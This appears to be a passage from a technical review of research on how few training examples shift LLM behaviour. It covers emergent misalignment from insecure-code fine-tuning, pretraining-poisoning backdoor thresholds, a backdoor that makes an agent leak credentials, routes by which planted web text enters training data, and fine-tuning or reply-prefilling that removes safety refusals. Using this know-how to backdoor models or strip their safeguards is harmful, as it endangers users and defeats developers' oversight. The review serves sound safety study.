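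*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports evidence for the opposite view. It tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training while others became unsolvable, so the total could hide the new successes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities by combining simple steps the model can already do into longer chains. The opposing views overlap, since a new chain of familiar steps could be described as either a new ability or a better use of old ones.

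Training on one problem can also undo progress on another. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes models trained on one problem after another, with up to 700 updates per problem and 16 sampled answers per update. When one model returned to its first problem, it improved on that problem but lost some of what it had gained from the others. This loss would not be expected if each problem only activated the same general skill.

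### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It produced text telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the same kind of insecure code came with an educational purpose. The effect therefore depended on the context of the insecure code as well as the code itself.

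The clearest evidence on sample size comes from a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained on 5,400 examples of insecure code, once each, in 43 steps of up to 128 examples. Using thousands of distinct examples once each is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues did.

Schreiber and Goldstein had each model complete each of 240 neutral sentences three times, and had another model score the results from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can weaken safety training somewhat, they compared every model with a copy trained on secure code. For example, both copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, completed a sentence about what they would do to someone who betrayed them. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the other copy wrote that it would confront the person with a gun.

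GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only 2 of 12 open models did so in both runs, which used different random seeds. Three others showed the effect in one run, and seven showed no clear effect. The two consistent models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, both had more than 200 billion weights, but that threshold seems specific to insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which a Qwen model with 32 billion weights showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

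They also checked the models during training. On average, models had gained 93% of their skill at writing insecure code by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, so a developer could often avoid the side effect by stopping early. That checkpoint sometimes came early in the run, even though the models had learned most of the task by then. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it was step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples, while for other models it came as late as step 36. A checkpoint counted as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the secure copy, so a weak effect could already have been present.

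Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual relationship, with misalignment growing steadily in most runs as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, but none produced a model that learned the data equally well and behaved noticeably better. The choice of data may explain the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested medical advice and found it harder to separate the task from the misbehaviour there, perhaps because bad advice is closer to general harmfulness than bad code is.

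The learning rate also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein could not inspect GPT-4o during training, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the original setting. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task.

### How much depends on the examples and the test

The effect of a few examples depends heavily on which ones they are, not just how many. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each harmful example contributed to misalignment and then trained models on small selections. Training on one selection of 5% of the data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size led to only 20%. Removing a fifth of the harmful examples lowered the rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

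*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote the prompts in three training sets to look like requests for advice, ordinary chat or code, while keeping the content the same. The format alone could greatly change how much misalignment the training produced.

Reported rates also depend on the test. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues found about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions they had picked for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, which is strong evidence that the harmful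 answers in the training data caused it.

Researchers have also misjudged how quickly the effect can be reversed because of surface features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They used 6,000 questions, each with one risky answer and one safe answer. The first stage made the model misaligned. In the second, 40 safe examples seemed to correct it, and it then stayed aligned through further training on risky advice.

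That looked like fast, durable learning until Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The model may have learned to write longer answers rather than to prefer safe ones in a lasting way. Rao and colleagues studied only one model and tested it mainly on eight questions, so their result is better evidence that unmatched data can mislead than of how many examples realignment takes.

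### Why a habit might change faster than a fact

All these cases seem to differ from learning a new fact, which a model needs to see many times before it can use it. The usual explanation is that the model has to store a new fact but only has to select a behaviour it already has.

Part of the difference is how far training must raise the probability. If a model gives blunt answers 10% of the time, getting to 50% requires raising the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 2.2. An invented name with a starting probability of 0.00001 needs a rise of 11.5 to reach 50%.

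Examples of a habit can also reinforce each other more than facts can. A thousand different examples of blunt answers push the weights partly in the same direction, so their effects add up. Unrelated facts share little beyond their format, so the model has to learn each one mostly from the times it sees that fact. A shared direction of this kind probably contributed to the model's improvement on unseen scientific papers in Banaei and colleagues' experiment.

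One prediction of this account is that a lost ability should return faster than a model could learn it from scratch. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) supports this with models that had trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions and then lost much of their reasoning ability during further fine-tuning. A few updates on 32 examples each, with no example repeated, restored it. The models also recovered after 20 updates on data that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, so they had evidently lost the habit of reasoning rather than the knowledge behind it.

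Another prediction is that single examples help most where a model already has some success. Wu and colleagues' results fit this, but the test is partly circular because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have this restriction, since the developer supplies the answers.

If fine-tuning selects from behaviour that already exists, its outcome should also be predictable from the original model. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how well it would later behave on that question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also favours the selection account, but one of its tests failed. The test used the original model to score each training example, in order to rank datasets by how much misalignment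 they would cause. The two most harmful datasets ranked no higher than a harmless educational one.

Priming doesn't fit the account neatly either. Sun and colleagues' models had already learned the word "vermilion", but it spread to other contexts most when it was least probable in the training text. Under a selection account, the largest changes should be in behaviour that was already likely. The difference may lie in what each study measured. A surprising word takes more training to learn in its own context, and the larger weight changes may then affect other contexts.

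Emergent misalignment is also not especially fast when measured in examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a significant effect after training on about 1,000 examples of insecure code. Gaber and colleagues' models stopped improving on an invented fact after about the same number of exposures. The comparison is rough, because each DeepSeek batch contained 128 relevant examples, while each fact made up a tiny part of a batch of web text. The change in DeepSeek took fewer than 20 training steps. A fair test would train the same model on a new fact and a new habit, with the same learning rate, share of each batch and starting probability.

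## How many poisoned documents it takes to plant a behaviour

An attacker can try to change a model's behaviour by publishing text that a developer may later collect as training data. A text placed in training data for this purpose is called a poisoned document. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare string of characters. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

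A larger training set gives no protection against poisoning if the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the data does not. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the share of the data that the attacker controls. This implies that large models are hard to poison, because even a small share of their training data is many documents. For example, 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

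### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran each combination with three random seeds.

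The planted behaviour was to produce random text after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a loss of about 3 nats per token, and a perplexity of 400 to about 6. They considered a perplexity increase of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse.

With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250 or 500 it worked at every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. In the largest run, that is

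$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens for the smallest model, a share 22 times as large.

Of the numbers of poisoned documents the researchers tried, 250 was the smallest that worked, so the exact threshold could be lower. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also published curves of perplexity against the number of poisoned documents seen. In the models with 7 and 13 billion weights, triggered output began to break down after about 100 to 125 documents, while the smallest models needed about 150 to 250. The large models therefore needed, if anything, slightly fewer documents than the small ones, and 100 may have been just too few to plant the behaviour in them.

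### Why a count could matter more than a share

The length of a training run matters to a poisoned document mainly through the text that follows it, which may undo part of its effect. If $g_i$ is the gain from the *i*-th poisoned document and $r_i$ is the share of that gain that survives to the end, the total from *n* documents is roughly

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,r_i$$

If later text does not reduce the gains, every $r_i$ is close to 1 and the total depends only on the number of documents. Later text reduces a gain when it pushes the relevant weights in the opposite direction. This effect should be small for a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, because no clean document shows the model what normally follows it. Eichin and colleagues similarly found that updates from other data hardly disturbed rare texts that a model had memorised. The poisoned documents also all teach the same response,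 so their gains add up, much as the gains from repeated exposures to one paper did in Banaei and colleagues' experiment.

Facts do fade between exposures, however. The last column below estimates what would happen if backdoors faded the same way. It applies Chang and colleagues' forgetting line for invented facts, which reaches zero after 105 billion tokens, to 250 evenly spaced documents.

| Training run | Tokens | Tokens between poisoned documents | Total left, in single gains |
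|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million weights | 12 billion | 48 million | 86 |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 1 billion | 11 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 5.93 trillion | 24 billion | 0.3 |

On this assumption, the 13-billion-weight model would keep an eighth as much as the smallest model, but the trigger affected it at least as strongly. Either backdoors fade more slowly than facts, or larger models learn more from each document. Souly and colleagues think the second effect may help offset the extra clean text.

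The runs with half and twice the usual data can partly separate these explanations, because they vary the amount of clean text but not the model. For the 2-billion-weight model, four times as much clean text should have halved the total on the forgetting line, but the model's output broke down after about the same number of poisoned documents. This suggests that backdoors fade slowly, though a twofold difference would be hard to see in such noisy curves.

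The Olmo 3 row is an extrapolation to a run that nobody has poisoned. The poisoned documents would be more than twenty times farther apart than in any run where the attack succeeded, so even slow fading of each document's effect could weaken the attack.

### Documents or training steps

Souly and colleagues also planted a different backdoor in a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

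The model needed more examples when many of them came in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. This fits the rule for a single step, since training averages the gradients in a batch, so a hundred similar examples push the weights in much the same direction as one would. When whole batches were poisoned, the model learned the behaviour in about four steps, which used about 4,100 examples. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered through a long run, nearly every one falls in a different step, so the number of steps that include poison is almost the same as the number of poisoned documents.

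Four poisoned batches were enough whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean ones. Clean text before the poison therefore seems to offer no protection. This experiment doesn't test the effect of clean text between poisoned documents, and longer runs have more of it.

### A theory in which the share still matters

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. They study a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts them by a trigger of strength *A*, and gives them the wrong label.

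The simplifications are considerable. The points in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the neuron finds the best least-squares fit to unlimited data. It also has a quadratic feature that the researchers align with the trigger in advance, as a stand-in for what a real network would learn. For a small fraction and a strong trigger, the attack's success rate is then

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^4}{4+\pi A^4}\right)$$

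where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *S* measures how far apart the classes are. For a neuron without the quadratic feature, the last fraction becomes $\pi A^2/(2+\pi A^2)$. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as much of the data, the trigger must be ten times as strong to compensate without the feature, but only 3.2 times as strong with it.

This can explain why poisoning takes few documents, but not why the number needed stays constant as the training data grows. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger in small and large models, so *A* should stay fixed while π falls. With *S* = 1.5, the formula predicts that an attack's success rate falls from 90% to 15% when the same number of poisoned examples is spread over 22 times as much data. An unpoisoned neuron would already make the same mistake 7% of the time. The neuron without the quadratic feature also gives 15%, so learning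 the feature doesn't reduce dilution when the trigger strength is fixed.

The theory would match the experiments if a 13-billion-weight model responded to the trigger about 2.2 times as strongly as a 600-million-weight one, but nobody has measured this. The theory also describes a neuron trained until it reaches the best compromise between clean and poisoned data, whereas a model in pretraining may train on each document once and stop well before that point. Seddik and Seddik tested their predictions on simple data with poisoned fractions between 1% and 36%, thousands of times higher than the fraction in the largest language model's training data.

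### Counts in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, fewer examples can be enough. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They also planted this behaviour and the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each model saw every example once.

The German backdoor's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Formulas fitted to the Llama and GPT-3.5 results imply that a dataset 100 times larger requires only three to five more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact figure is unreliable, but dataset size clearly had little effect.

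The learning rate had a much larger effect. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor from 90 to 20. GPT-3.5 also needed more examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the difference could be due to the model, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, but their threshold was about ten times higher. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to act as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent leak the user's credentials while doing its normal work, once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. In 161 runs, they varied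 the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training losses, but their backdoor success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of where the threshold is.

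The proportion of clean data affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models met that threshold.

The type of trigger may help explain the higher threshold. Each poisoned conversation had a clean counterpart that was identical apart from the year and the leak, so much of the clean data trained the model against the planted behaviour. But Souly and colleagues also trained on examples of the model refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the two studies used different models, training methods and definitions of success. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, which is a weaker test of dilution than a hundredfold increase.

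### What later training removes

Continued training on clean text weakens a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia model, the switch to German became less reliable over at least 1,700 further steps of ordinary pretraining. In one run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of time, as in Chang and colleagues' forgetting curves for facts. The speed of the decline varied with how the poisoned documents had been distributed over earlier batches, even though every version started near 100% success.

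When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of the Llama model's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. But a similar amount of clean data barely reduced the success rate when the poisoned examples were mixed through it. Clean data can therefore erase a backdoor, and the number of poisoned examples needed can stay constant only if new ones arrive before the effect of the old ones has faded.

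Training that directly contradicts the planted behaviour weakens it faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia.

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four planted behaviours through every stage of training a chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then put them through fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), both with clean data.

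| Planted behaviour | Effect after chatbot training |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating a private prompt after a trigger | Leaked more than an ordinary prompt attack in models above 1 billion weights |
| Favouring a product or a false claim, without a trigger | A consistent shift |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable increase |

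Safety training may have removed the last behaviour because it teaches a model to refuse those requests. Some trace remained, since the trigger often still made the output incoherent. The models may also have had too little training to learn to give coherent harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish behaviour with less poisoned data. It clearly persisted at 0.001% of the training data, or 1 million tokens, about 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data.

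Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned harmful backdoors into finished models and found that they survived later safety training, especially in larger models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning a model on a harmless backdoor would overwrite a hidden one. In the 100 cases where the harmless backdoor took hold, it erased the original about 56% of the time. Neither the type of trigger nor the extent of fine-tuning reliably predicted the outcome.

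### A harder behaviour than gibberish

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more demanding behaviour than producing gibberish. They wanted an agent to run one particular command chosen by an attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned data, then used only clean data for fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They counted an attack on a given request as successful if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

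These are the results at the end of all training for the more effective of two poison designs:

| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0% to 1.4% in four runs |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6% to 20.8% in three runs |
| 500,000 | 100 million | Averages of 2.1% to 92.7%, depending on model size and trigger |

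These documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' study. The second row is therefore the fairest comparison by token count with their 250 documents, and the attack still almost always failed there. It is unclear whether so few documents planted no backdoor or later training removed it. A test before fine-tuning would miss most backdoors, because the models had not yet learned to follow a chat format.

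The runs at the three lower doses had only one seed each. The largest result for 50,000 documents, 20.8%, came from the 1.7-billion-weight model. The 4-billion-weight model reached 0.8% with the same number of documents in 2.5 times as much text. Dilution could explain the difference, but so could chance. Even at the highest dose, success rates in one setting ranged from 24% to 84% across three seeds.

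At the highest dose, larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger, average success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7% as the models grew, although all had seen the same number of poisoned documents. The poison's design mattered just as much, since the weaker design reached 3.2% in the largest model with the same trigger and number of poisoned tokens.

The results also suggest that a trigger's rarity doesn't fully explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Ordinary text should do the least to counteract a trigger that almost never occurs in it, but such a trigger reached only 10.5% in the largest model, while one that could occur in normal requests reached 92.7%. This may be partly because the test requests with the common trigger asked for setup work, where the planted command was more plausible, while those with the rare trigger asked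 for unrelated tasks.

### How much planted text reaches a training set

These thresholds count documents that a model trains on, and much of what an attacker publishes never reaches the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much is lost with a method they call HalfLife. They simulated adding short passages to public comment sections on pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use. They then ran the pages through the filters for Olmo 3's training data.

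About 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the passages on those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying these gives

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or a chance of about 0.13% that a passage aimed at a random page would enter the training set. At that rate, 250 inclusions would take nearly 200,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation, but 250 of their inclusions would not match Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Their passages averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text.

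Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false or biased claims. Gibberish output, the behaviour with the lowest known threshold in pretraining, may therefore also be one of the easiest to filter out.

To see what the surviving claims do, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor. They measured how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model did. Larger models trained on more text, so some runs had similar amounts of poison but shares that differed tenfold:

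| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million weights | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 150 million weights | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |

After pretraining, the first two models had shifted by similar amounts even though their shares of poison differed, which is what we would expect if only the amount of poison mattered. The other two models fit this pattern less well. Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the shift in the larger models. The poison in each run came from only 40 distinct passages, so the models must have seen each one many times, whereas Souly and colleagues used hundreds of different documents.

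The HalfLife estimate comes from a simulation with one developer's filters, and other developers may remove more or less. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl, an archive of real web pages, found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. This shows that the material can enter the supply of training text, but not that it has changed any model's answers.

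### Why one document is not enough, and why the number varies

One poisoned document shifts a model's probabilities slightly, just as any other document does. The planted behaviour becomes common only once it is about as probable as the normal response, which can take many small shifts. As an invented example, suppose that a model initially has a 0.1% chance of producing the planted response after the trigger, and that each document adds a lasting 0.05 to the log-odds:

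| Poisoned documents | Log-odds | Probability of the planted response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.10% |
| 1 | −6.86 | 0.11% |
| 100 | −1.91 | 13% |
| 138 | 0 | 50% |
| 250 | 5.59 | 99.6% |

If each document adds 0.05 to the log-odds of the behaviour, 100 documents can look like a failure and 250 like a complete success. The 0.05 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the gain per document in this way. But steady learning can produce a sharp threshold for planted behaviour, as it can for recitation.

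If $L_0$ is the initial log-odds, $L^*$ the log-odds at which the attack counts as successful, *g* the average gain per document and *r* the share that lasts, the number required is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{L^*-L_0}{g\,r}$$

Studies differ in how probable the behaviour is at the start, the success rate they require, the gain from the poisoned documents, and the share of that gain that lasts. Before poisoning, a model is far less likely to produce an exact command than some kind of gibberish, because countless different strings count as gibberish. Pallakonda and colleagues required 90% success on single attempts, while Hu and colleagues required one success in 32. The gain depends on the length and design of the documents, the learning rate and the batch, and the share that lasts depends on whether later training opposes the behaviour.

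*Winter Soldier* reports that poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens in models' training data made the models learn secret responses that the data never contained.

In the invented example, a command that starts with a probability of one in a billion would need about 410 documents to reach 50%. If later training removed nine-tenths of each gain, it would need about 4,100.

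## How few examples weaken or restore safety training

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually has to teach a model a response that it almost never gives. Making a model stop refusing harmful requests takes less training, because the model could answer many of them before its safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 and Gemma models that had only been pretrained gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful requests, respectively. The safety-trained versions did so for 0% and 2.1%.

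### Ten examples, fifty exposures

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known result on how few examples can undo safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned two chatbots for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other requests and counted the answers to which GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score.

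| Distinct examples | Total exposures | Training steps (Llama 2) | Harmful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 250 | 25 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 500 | 50 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Ten examples caused nearly all the damage to GPT-3.5's safety training. Fifty examples weakened Llama 2's more than ten did, but that run also had five times as many training steps, so we can't tell from the table whether variety or repetition made the difference.

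Training on harmless data also weakened refusals. After one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. A second collection, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. A company that customises a chatbot for its own business could therefore accidentally weaken the chatbot's refusals.

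### What newer models show

Newer models have not been noticeably harder to corrupt. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on 100 harmful examples. Afterward, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 2025, complied with 96.4% of the harmful test requests, up from none, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 95.5%, up from 1.5%.

The results for harmless data depend more on how the training is done. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, or 500 exposures in 25 steps. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. These increases are much larger than those from a full epoch of Alpaca in 2023, probably in part because the learning rate was 2.5 times the one used for Llama 2 then and the batches were less than a sixth of the size.

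Training this aggressive also lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen lost almost as much of its safety as Llama but only 4.6 points on the same test, so general damage can't fully explain the loss. But when Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of updating every weight, Llama complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests after the same 100 examples, and with 44.8% after 5,000.

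Training a model to reason at length can also erode refusals, though the measured effect is smaller. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that 15.4% of responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, were unsafe, compared with 10.5% from the Qwen model it was built from. They also found that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 31.7% of requests with its reasoning mode off and 40.8% with it on. The weights were the same in both modes, so the refusal rate can change without any change to the model.

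### The first few words of a reply

A few examples can weaken or restore safety training partly because refusals depend heavily on how a reply begins. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues (2024) made the pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. Pretraining had already taught these models that text that opens with a refusal normally continues as one.

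The probability of a complete harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_2,\dots,h_n\mid x,h_1)$$

Safety training can make this product tiny by lowering the first factor, the probability of the opening token, while barely changing the second. The model then refuses reliably, but anything that raises the first factor again brings back the whole answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

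They think ordinary safety training encourages this shortcut. People who write example refusals have no reason to start with a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so training can't penalise them.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. The safety-trained model assigns very low probability to the openings of harmful answers, so those tokens have the highest loss and the largest gradients. In Llama 2, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. With batches of 64 drawn from 100 examples, the model had seen at most 384 examples after six steps, counting repeats.

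Deeper safety training is harder to undo, but it can still be undone, which suggests that shallowness is not the only problem. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the fine-tuned model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time. It also lost less of its safety than the original model when further fine-tuned on harmless data. Harmful fine-tuning still made it unsafe, though often less so than the original.

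*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger effect later in replies. Its staged training suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. This should help when an attacker supplies the opening of a reply, but the Llama 2 result is a reason to doubt that suppressing unsafe answers deeper into the reply is enough to protect a model from further training.

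### A refusal signal that survives

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of a model's internal activity. At each token, this activity is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is one pattern across the list. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in chatbots to a single direction. If refusal depends on one direction, a small change to the weights that produce or use it could have a large effect on behaviour.

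Guo and colleagues looked for where in the model refusal fails after harmless fine-tuning. They converted the activity after each layer of Llama 3.1 into token probabilities and compared the tokens that typically begin a refusal with those that begin a compliant answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal tokens were more probable in the late layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. The model had apparently kept the information that a request should be refused, but that information no longer determined the reply.

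They therefore describe safety training as a problem of routing, in which pretraining gives the model its representations of harmful content and safety training connects them to refusals. To find out which weights the connection depends on, they measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to changes in each part of the network. Harmless fine-tuning made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one set of weights in the final layer, but answers to science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive.

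Another of their tests reveals less than it seems to about which layer was damaged. They copied the final layer's activity from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one at the start of the reply, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal tokens. But the model computes its next token directly from the final layer's activity, so copying it would have had much the same effect if the damage had been in an earlier layer.

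A simpler test supports the routing account better. Llama was given extra safety training on 256 examples and then fine-tuned on harmless data, after which it complied with 85.7% of harmful requests. When its replies were made to begin with an apology, compliance fell to 34.9%. In a version trained on 10,000 safety examples, the same change reduced compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%. An apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the models must have kept most of what they needed to refuse.

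### How much single examples contribute

Some harmless examples erode refusals much more than others. To measure this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, first identified the directions in which a model's weights change when it is trained on unsafe answers and when it is given safety training. During fine-tuning on harmless data, the models' weights moved steadily in the unsafe direction and hardly at all in the safe one.

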